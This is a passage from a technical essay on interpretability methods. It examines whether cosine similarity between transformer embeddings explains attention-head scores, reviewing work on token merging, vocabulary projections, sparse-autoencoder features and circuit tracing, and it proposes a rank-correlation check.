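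Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that such cosines can be arbitrary. They studied linear models with two training objectives, one of which penalises only the size of the product of the two matrices of vectors. Under that objective, multiplying each coordinate of the user vectors by any non-zero number and dividing the same coordinate of the item vectors by it can change the cosines, but the solution remains equally good. In a special case with as many coordinates as items, one choice of these numbers makes all the item vectors orthogonal, so each item is similar only to itself. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, the item cosines looked very different under different choices. *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (2015) had already warned that rescaling the vectors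 in this way changes their similarities.

The other objective penalises the two matrices separately. Its solution is unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity.

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that training causes the problem, rather than cosine similarity itself. If training forces all item vectors to have length 1, stretching one coordinate would break that constraint. Normalising only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed the directions. Bouhsine's proof overlooks that stretching one coordinate and shrinking another can leave a vector's length unchanged, but the result holds if the item vectors are varied enough. Likewise, normalising queries and keys in attention removes the freedom to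 stretch coordinates only because the model uses the normalised vectors during training.

A language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its final vector with that token's output embedding, and then applies a softmax. In *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Nielsen and Grivas prove that for any two tokens, there is another model with exactly the same probabilities in which their output embeddings have a cosine similarity of 1 or −1.

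The shift in *AttentionViz* shows how this is possible. Adding one vector to all the output embeddings changes every score by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. The same applies to a head's keys if the head doesn't rotate or normalise them. Adding $(-1, -0.5)$ to the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ gives $(0, -0.5)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, with a cosine of −1. Adding $(-1, 1)$ instead gives $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$, with a cosine of 1. GPT-2's key bias is such a shift, so cosines between its keys depend partly on a vector that doesn't affect attention.

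Shifts do not affect the differences between vectors. For softmax models, Nielsen and Grivas find that the cosines between all such differences determine which rankings of the outputs a model can produce. Taking differences between keys removes the effect of shifts, but the matrix $A$ still changes the angles between those differences.

### Why comparing keys still works in practice

In *Token Merging*, Bolya, Fu and colleagues (2022) use the similarity of keys to speed up vision transformers. In each layer, their method divides the tokens into two sets, links every token in the first set to the most similar one in the second, and averages the most similar pairs. Eight merges in each of 24 layers remove 98% of an image's tokens. Using a ViT-L model without retraining it, they tested several vectors for measuring similarity.

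| Vectors compared | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| No merging | 85.96% |
| Keys | 84.25% |
| Queries | 84.04% |
| Values | 83.80% |
| Token vectors, merging after attention | 83.70% |
| Token vectors, merging before attention | 83.02% |

The last row differs from the others in both what it compares and where the merging takes place, so the fair comparison for keys is with token vectors after attention, which score 0.55 points lower. This advantage is modest, since dropping tokens at random instead of merging them gives 79.22%.

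Comparing keys is a reasonable way to choose which tokens to merge because two tokens with the same key are interchangeable as targets of attention in that head. Merging needs tokens that are interchangeable in a similar sense, but in later layers too. Bolya and colleagues give a different reason, that token vectors contain irrelevant detail and keys already summarise each token for use in a dot product. This reason is weaker because a head takes dot products of keys with queries, not with other keys, and comparing queries works almost as well for merging.

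The choice of $A$ also matters less for near-duplicates. Identical keys stay identical whatever $A$ is, and only a very uneven matrix can move nearly identical keys far apart. The method merges only the most similar pairs, so it depends mostly on similarities that are less sensitive to $A$.

Training may also favour some choices of $A$ over others. Weight decay, a common training technique, penalises large entries in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately, like the second objective that Steck and colleagues studied. For a mode of strength $\sigma$, the two matrices contribute factors $a$ and $b$ with $ab = \sigma$. The penalty $a^2 + b^2$ is smallest when both are $\sqrt{\sigma}$. If training reached this minimum in every mode, the dot product of two keys would be

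$$k_i^T k_j = \sum_n \sigma_n\, (v_n^T y_i)(v_n^T y_j).$$

It would compare the tokens along the directions in which the head reads keys, weighting each direction by its strength. That is a sensible measure of how similar two tokens are as keys. However, training may not reach the minimum in practice, and a strong mode can have little effect on real data.

*Token Merging* averages the keys of all heads, which seems harder to justify because each head can have its own $A$. Reversing the sign of one head's queries and keys changes the average but no attention score. Yet averaging lowers accuracy by only 0.07 points compared with joining the heads' keys into one long vector (84.25% against 84.32%). Random projection could explain why. The dot product of two sums of keys equals the dot product of the long vectors plus terms that pair one head's key with another's. If the heads' coordinates are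 unrelated, these extra terms tend to cancel.

Other work uses keys as features. Pan and colleagues cite three studies in which keys worked best as image features for tasks such as dividing a picture into objects. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026) first discards some tokens and then merges others, matching them by the cosine similarity between their keys.

But comparing keys doesn't always work better. *MaMe & MaRe* (Huo and Li, 2026) introduced a different merging method and tested it on a ViT-B model trained with labels. Accuracy was 83.35% when the method compared token vectors, 71.63% when it compared keys, and 69.01% when it compared keys averaged over heads.

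One likely reason is that this method merges tokens whose cosine exceeds a threshold, whereas *Token Merging* always merges a fixed number of the most similar pairs. With a threshold, the size of the cosines matters as well as their order, so a value that suits token vectors may be wrong for keys. If the threshold were too low for keys, the model should have merged more tokens and run faster, but it processed about 72 images per second with keys and 73 with token vectors. These speeds show no sign of extra merging, although the time spent handling the keys could hide some. The two studies also used different models and training, so they don't settle which vectors are better in general.

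A direct way to find out how much the results depend on $A$ would be to insert uneven matrices into a trained model, confirm that its outputs without merging stay the same, and run the merging again. Another option is to replace the ordinary cosine with a comparison that $A$ cannot change. Let $C$ be the average of $qq^T$ over a sample of the head's queries, and let $\bar k$ be the mean key. The quantity

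$$(k_i - \bar k)^T\, C\, (k_j - \bar k)$$

is the average, over those queries, of the product of the two keys' scores after subtracting each query's mean score. It depends only on scores, so moving $A$ leaves it unchanged, and subtracting the mean removes any shift. Dividing it by the square roots of the same quantity for each key with itself gives a cosine. A value of 1 means that, apart from a common factor, the two keys' scores depart from the average in the same way for every query in the sample. In a rotary model, the scores would also have to come from fixed distances, because rotation can change which keys a query scores alike.

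## How interpretability studies deal with the gap

Even comparing keys independently of $A$ doesn't explain why a particular query matched a particular key. Interpretability studies address that question in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they still rely on the input cosine.

### Keeping the cosine

The smallest fix is to keep using the input cosine and state that it leaves out $W_Q$ and $W_K$. A brief search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that do this. This is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because the search could have missed a caveat in a footnote.

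*Future of AI Models*, the paper on model collapse, uses attention to justify cosine similarity. It argues that training raises the attention scores of related tokens, and that this draws their vectors together. The second step doesn't follow, because a head can raise the score of two related tokens through changes to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ alone, without moving their vectors. This happened in the heads that Lee and colleagues trained on fixed random encodings.

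The measured rise in similarity among Wikipedia articles doesn't depend on the argument about attention. The embeddings come from bge-large-en-v1.5, an encoder trained to place texts with similar meanings close together and other texts further apart, which is a direct reason to compare its vectors by cosine. The forecast of model collapse around 2035 has a separate problem, because the paper's conclusion treats 90% of a rise in similarity as a similarity of 90%. The fitted curve levels off at an average cosine of 0.44, and 2035 is the year by which it covers 90% of the rise from 0.35.

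### Scoring the whole vocabulary with $M$

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, keep the token embeddings but put the head's matrix back between them. Let $E$ have one column for each vocabulary item, containing its token embedding. Then

$$E^T M E$$

is a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary item. The entry in row "red" and column "blue" is the unscaled score that $M$ gives when the embedding of "red" forms the query and that of "blue" forms the key. With GPT-2's 50,257 items the table has about 2.5 billion entries per head, so people read only the largest.

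Dar and colleagues derive the table from an exact identity. If $E'$ is a matrix with $EE' = I$, then for any two layer inputs

$$x^T M y = (E^T x)^T \, (E' M E'^T) \, (E^T y).$$

The vector $E^T x$ lists the dot products of $x$ with every token embedding, so the identity rewrites the score as a sum over pairs of vocabulary items. In practice, $E^T$ replaces $E'$ because a reader can take in only the top few items of a list, and with an exact inverse those few represent the whole vector poorly. The middle factor then becomes $E^T M E$, but the sum no longer equals the score.

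They also ignore bias vectors and the normalisation step, reasoning that normalisation changes only a vector's length. GPT-2's learned gains also change its direction, but folding them into $M$ beforehand solves this. A harder problem is that the entries are real scores only for a first-layer head, and only when the effect of position is left out. The L1H5 study came closer to L1H5's real inputs by adding the first feed-forward block's output to each embedding.

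Each row of the table compares one pattern vector, $M^T x$, with all the embeddings by dot product, which favours long embeddings. McCormick's *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections* uses cosine instead. It tests four words on all 48 heads in the first four layers of BERT-base. For "couch", head 6 in layer 2 returned "couch" (cosine 0.23), "sofa" (0.20) and "lagoon" (0.17). Head 1 in layer 1 returned [CLS], the token that opens every BERT input (0.55).

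McCormick gives no baseline for these numbers, but a rough one can be calculated by assuming that embeddings point evenly in all directions. Their cosines with a random pattern in 768 dimensions would then have a standard deviation of 0.036, and the highest cosine among BERT-base's 30,522 vocabulary items would be about 0.15 by chance. The cosine for "couch" is well above that level, and the one for "lagoon" is barely above it. Real embeddings share common directions, so a better baseline would use the patterns that the same head produces for unrelated words.

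The GPT-2 half of the experiment needs such a baseline even more. Its patterns come from running vectors in a sentence about a senator who used to be a Democrat. One head in layer 5 returned "Libertarian" with a cosine of 0.031, in a list that also included "Welcome" and "Amelia". The published commentary, written by OpenAI's o3-mini-high, treats this as a sign that some heads respond to the political context, but a cosine that low is not evidence of that.

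*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) gives a proper way to test vocabulary tables. Its method, MAPS, uses the product of a head's value and output weights, which determines what the head writes once it has attended to a token. For a relation such as "country to capital", the head's score is the share of countries whose correct capital is among the top items in the country's row. The design carries over to the query-key matrix, which Elhelo and Geva note still needs the same treatment.

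In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads' scores correlated with how often the heads promoted the right word when the model ran. The correlation over heads was 0.71 to 0.95 for most of the relations tested. Context weakened some of these correlations. For "word to last letter", the correlation fell from 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself to 0.36 with ordinary attention.

In Pythia 12B, switching off the heads with the highest scores for capitals lowered accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero but didn't affect tasks for other relations. Switching off random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. The heads for comparatives ("fast" to "faster") were less specific, since switching them off also lowered accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%.

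A version for $M$ would list word pairs such as "red" and "blue", find the heads whose tables rank these pairs highly, and check whether those heads attend from one word to the other in real text. Elhelo and Geva point out that the largest entries of such a table can all come from a few rows or from embeddings with large norms, so taking the largest entries from each of many rows is safer than taking the largest entries of the whole table.

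### Splitting the score into pairs of features

Vocabulary tables treat each token's vector as a single item, but a layer input combines many properties, and a high score may depend on just one of them in each token. Kamath and colleagues therefore split the vectors before applying $M$. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, which researchers name by looking at the texts where it is active. Let $f_i$ be the features, and let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be their strengths in the query token and the key token. The unscaled score is then

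$$x^T M y = \sum_i \sum_j a_i \, b_j \; f_i^T M f_j \; + \; \text{terms with the autoencoder's bias and error}.$$

The dot product of the two inputs has the same expansion, with $f_i^T f_j$ in place of $f_i^T M f_j$. If different features are nearly orthogonal, almost all of the dot product comes from features that both tokens have. The score can also come from features that only one of the tokens has, because $M$ can pair any feature with any other.

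The cosine similarity of two inputs can differ greatly from their query-key similarity. In one study, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to answer yes or no to whether bananas are yellow. In one group of heads, a "yellow" feature in the query token and "banana" features in the key token raised the attention score, while "red" with "banana" lowered it. In another group, both effects were reversed. Two heads in the same layer receive the same pair of inputs, so the input cosine is the same for both, yet one may attend to "banana" because the colour fits and the other because it doesn't.

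Kamath and colleagues tested their explanation for the prompt about Aunt Sally by changing the model. They picked the heads that carried most of the information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt", roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. At "Sally", they reduced the feature for the name of an aunt or uncle, but only in the keys of those heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

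The terms add up to the whole score, but those that include the autoencoder's error can't be interpreted. In a multiple-choice question, these errors obscured how the model arrived at the correct answer. The method also explains only one score at a time, whereas an attention weight depends on the scores of the competing keys as well. Those scores are available, but researchers have to search them by hand for the ones that matter.

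Autoencoders of this kind try to reproduce the whole running vector, including everything the heads ignore. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes a method that learns features for attention alone, in two steps:

1. Two networks read the layer input. One turns it into a few query features and from these computes queries for all the heads, and the other does the same for keys. Training makes the resulting attention weights match the true ones. It also matches them when only one of the two sides is a reconstruction, which keeps the learned queries and keys from differing from the model's own by a matrix such as $A$.
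2. A mask removes as many pairs of query and key features as it can without changing the attention weights much.

The tests covered layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, with 2,400 features on each side. Across twelve heads, that gives 69 million possible combinations, and the mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 of them. Much of the reduction came from the 80 to 95% of features that had stopped responding to any input during training. Among the working features, the mask still removed 80 to 90% of the combinations.

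Attention weights rebuilt in this way recovered nearly all the performance that the model lost without the layer's attention pattern, although that loss was small. Some pairs made sense, such as one that linked months to numbers that could be the day, but many others were hard to interpret. The same pair was the most active on the test sentences in two layer-10 heads, L10H0, which copies names, and L10H7, which suppresses copying. Knowing why a head attends to a name is therefore not enough to explain what the head does with it.

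The same write-up includes a warning about any similarity computed from weights. If a query feature and a key feature never occur in the same text, a high score between them does not hurt the model's predictions. Training may therefore leave them close together because this saves space. A large value of $f_i^T M f_j$ matters only if the features occur together, in the right order and at sufficient strength.

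Lee and colleagues avoid learned features altogether, but the researcher must choose the property to look for. For each query, they take some keys that match it in this property and some that don't, with everything else as equal as possible. They average the matrix $qk^T$ over each group and subtract:

$$\Delta C = E[qk^T \mid \text{match}] - E[qk^T \mid \text{no match}].$$

The diagonal entries of $qk^T$ add up to $q^T k$, so the trace of $\Delta C$ is the amount by which a match raises the average unscaled score. The singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions in which queries and keys encode the property, and the number of sizeable singular values indicates how many dimensions the property takes up.

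One study examined heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each category, such as fruits or vehicles, needed only one dimension. The study also examined heads that answer questions about a text that puts nine things in nine boxes, such as which box the jam is in. A head can find the right box by the position of "jam" in the list or by the word itself. Position took up two or three dimensions, and the word took up nine or ten.

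To test these dimensions, they swapped two keys' coordinates along them and left the keys otherwise unchanged. In the list task, this moved attention from an item of the requested category to one of another category, though some attention stayed where it was. The swap worked much better than one along five random dimensions. In the box task, swapping either the position or the word moved part of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

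Lee and colleagues also split each query into a position part, a word part and a remainder, which splits each attention score into the same three parts. In their example sentence, the position part favours one wrong box, the word part favours another, and the remainder still contributes to the scores. In their artificial task, when the properties together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the method no longer recovered the right number of dimensions for each property.

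### Tracing one attention decision

The singular modes of $M$ can supply candidates when nobody knows which property to look for. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start from a single case of a head attending from one token to another. The running vector at each token is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. They split each output along the head's singular modes, so each candidate is one component's output along one direction. They rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then remove them, largest effect first, until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the earlier heads that produced those candidates gives a circuit for that prompt.

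The table compares these circuits with those from their previous method, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". The last column gives the share of directions that passed their interpretability test.

| Model | Components, before and now | Connections, before and now | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 → 85 | 639 → 154 | 63% |
| Pythia 160M | 123 → 76 | 354 → 147 | 50% |
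| Gemma-2 2B | 688 → 87 | 7,086 → 215 | 31% |

The test of interpretability is lenient. A language model wrote a short description of the texts that a direction responds to most, and the direction passed if a language model judge matched the description to those texts more often than to random ones. Even so, more than two thirds of the directions in the largest of the three models failed.

The circuits are small partly because the method defines a circuit as whatever is enough, when removed, to lower one attention weight. A circuit may leave out some of what kept attention to the competing keys low, and a different order of removal could give a different circuit. Franco and colleagues also don't trace what caused a feed-forward block's output, and they choose the threshold by a rule of thumb.

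With rotary embeddings, each distance between tokens would normally have its own matrix. The method instead applies an equivalent change to the token vectors, so one $M$ works for all positions and needs only one decomposition. But the vectors now include the effect of distance, so a direction found at one distance may partly encode that distance.

L9H9, a head in GPT-2 small, attends from the final "to" to the name that should come next. When that name came second in the opening pair (as in "Jack and Kelly", where Jack gives something to Kelly), the strongest match was a feature that the language model described as the second item in a parallel pair. Earlier heads had written this feature into both "Kelly" and "to". When the right name came first, L9H9 relied on other, more general cues about sentence structure. Because the head used different cues to find the right name in the two kinds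 of sentence, an explanation found on one kind of prompt needs testing on others.

### Changing what the claim names

The input cosine as a whole never causes a head's score, because the cosine also depends on directions that the head ignores. A causal claim must therefore be about something narrower, such as a feature both tokens share, and researchers can then test that claim with an intervention.

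To test a claim that a head attends from "Monday" to "Friday" because both are days of the week, a researcher can find the direction that encodes days of the week, remove it from the key token's layer input, and recompute the head's scores. The change should affect only this head's keys, because removing the direction from the running vector would also change the head's values and the inputs of every other head, and normalisation would rescale the rest of the vector. Kamath and colleagues restrict their changes to the query-key computation for the same reason.

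A large effect is hard to interpret without a comparison, so Lee and colleagues compare their exchange with one along the same number of random directions. Elhelo and Geva made the equivalent comparison for weights by switching off the same number of random heads, and they also measured performance on unrelated tasks. A drop in accuracy could simply mean that the model needs most of its parts, which the random heads help to check, or that the chosen heads are important for nearly everything, which the unrelated tasks help to check.

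The choice of which result to measure also matters. In the banana example, Kamath and colleagues added a "red" feature and reduced a "yellow" one on the query side. Attention to "banana" fell in the heads that respond to a fitting colour and rose in those that respond to a wrong colour, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" took larger changes. They suspect that several heads each check a different aspect of a correct statement, while a single mismatch is enough to reject a statement.

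Other heads can compensate for a change to one head, so an unchanged prediction is weaker evidence against a claim about that head than an unchanged attention weight. When Kamath and colleagues held the attention weights of all other heads fixed in the Aunt Sally experiment, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many heads. A study should therefore examine the head's own scores first and the model's output second.

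### A check of the proxy itself

Many studies only need to establish whether input cosines roughly predict attention scores, without explaining individual scores. Checking this directly takes little more than running the model once on a set of texts. Earlier work has done parts of this check. *AttentionViz* computed rank correlations for each head, though only after projection, and the L1H5 study plotted one head's scores against cosine. For texts of 256 tokens, the check could go as follows.

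1. Choose texts of the kind that the claim concerns, run the model, and save the layer inputs. Record whether they include the learned gains.
2. In each text, use the last 64 tokens as queries and tokens 2 to 192 as keys. This leaves out the first token and ensures that no query meets its own key.
3. Compute the input cosine for every pair, and each head's actual score with any bias vectors and rotation. The logarithm of the attention weight will do instead of the score, since for one query the two differ by a constant.
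4. For each head and query, compute the rank correlation between the 191 cosines and the 191 scores. Average over queries and texts to get one number per head.
5. Repeat the calculation with shuffled pairs and with centred inputs.
6. Report the results for all heads, not only their average.

A made-up example with one query shows what the exclusions and the last step are for. The two heads are in the same layer, so they share the column of cosines.

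| Key token | Input cosine | Score in head A | Score in head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.02 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| "river" | 0.62 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| "water" | 0.55 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| "boat" | 0.48 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| "paid" | 0.40 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| "of" | 0.31 | −0.2 | 4.0 |
| The query token itself | 1.00 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The rank correlation of $n$ keys is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

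where $d$ is the difference between a key's two ranks. With the five middle keys, the squared differences for head A add up to 2, so $\rho$ is 0.9. With all seven keys it is −0.32, because the first token has the lowest cosine and the highest score, and the query token itself has the reverse. The effect is this large only because there are so few keys.

For head B, the five middle keys give $\rho = -0.9$. Cosine predicts the scores well in both heads but in opposite directions, which can't be seen from the average correlation of zero. A useful report therefore gives the median correlation over heads, the range that covers most heads, and the share of heads with a negative correlation, preferably layer by layer. Chen and colleagues, whose layout of late queries and earlier keys resembles the one above, plotted query-key cosines for only one head in each layer. That suited their purpose but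 couldn't reveal differences between heads in the same layer.

Randomly shuffling the cosines shows how large a correlation can arise by chance. For one query with 191 keys, the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the 64 queries of a text were independent, their average correlation would have a standard deviation of only 0.009. But the queries share the same keys, and a head may prefer the same few keys for all of them. The shuffle should therefore reorder the keys in the same way for every query in a text, to preserve this dependence.

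In GPT-2, nearby tokens have similar position vectors, so a head that prefers nearby tokens will seem to prefer similar ones. Shuffling keys only among those at about the same distance from the query controls for this, because the shuffled pairs keep the effect and any additional correlation in the real pairs comes from something else. Later queries in this layout have no very near keys, so heads that attend to the previous token need a second run that includes every earlier token.

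Repeating the check with centred inputs shows how the vectors' shared direction affects the result. The mean subtracted should be computed from other texts, excluding first tokens. If the correlation rises after centring, the shared direction was obscuring some agreement; if it falls, part of the agreement came from tokens that were merely close to the mean. It is also useful to repeat the check without earlier occurrences of the query's own word, because repeated words have very high cosines and could produce most of the correlation in some heads.

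Rank correlation counts all 191 keys equally, although a head may give nearly all its weight to three of them. Reporting how often the key with the highest cosine is also the head's top-scoring key is therefore useful. By chance, the two would match in about one of every 191 queries. A head could have a correlation of 0.6 and still match no more often than that, in which case the cosine would not help predict where the head will attend.

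### What a cosine can support on its own

Cosine similarity between transformer inputs can support claims about representations if the baseline is right, but claims about an attention head require that head's weights.

| Claim | Is input cosine enough? |
|---|---|
| The layer-8 inputs of "cat" and "dog" are unusually close | Yes, in comparison with random pairs from the same layer |
| An encoder places recent articles closer together than older ones | Yes, for that encoder |
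| This head tends to score similar tokens higher | No; it takes the check above, for that head and kind of text |
| This head attended to "dog" because it resembles "cat" | No; it takes a named property and an intervention on it |
| This head ignores content, because similar and dissimilar pairs score alike | No; the head may respond to content that barely affects the cosine |

A caveat should say which vectors the study compared, what the comparison leaves out and whether anyone has checked the connection. For a layer with twelve heads, it could read:

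> This study measures cosine similarity between inputs to layer 8, after normalisation and before the query and key projections. Cosine similarity indicates how close the model's representations of two tokens are, but not how highly an attention head scores the pair, or why. Across the layer's 12 heads, the rank correlation between cosine and score within each query had a median of [value] and ranged from [value] to [value], compared with [value] for shuffled pairs.

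A study that hasn't run the check can replace the last sentence with "We have not tested how these cosines relate to the heads' scores." Neither version is enough if the abstract still explains attention by similarity. The study then has to change that claim or support it with an intervention.
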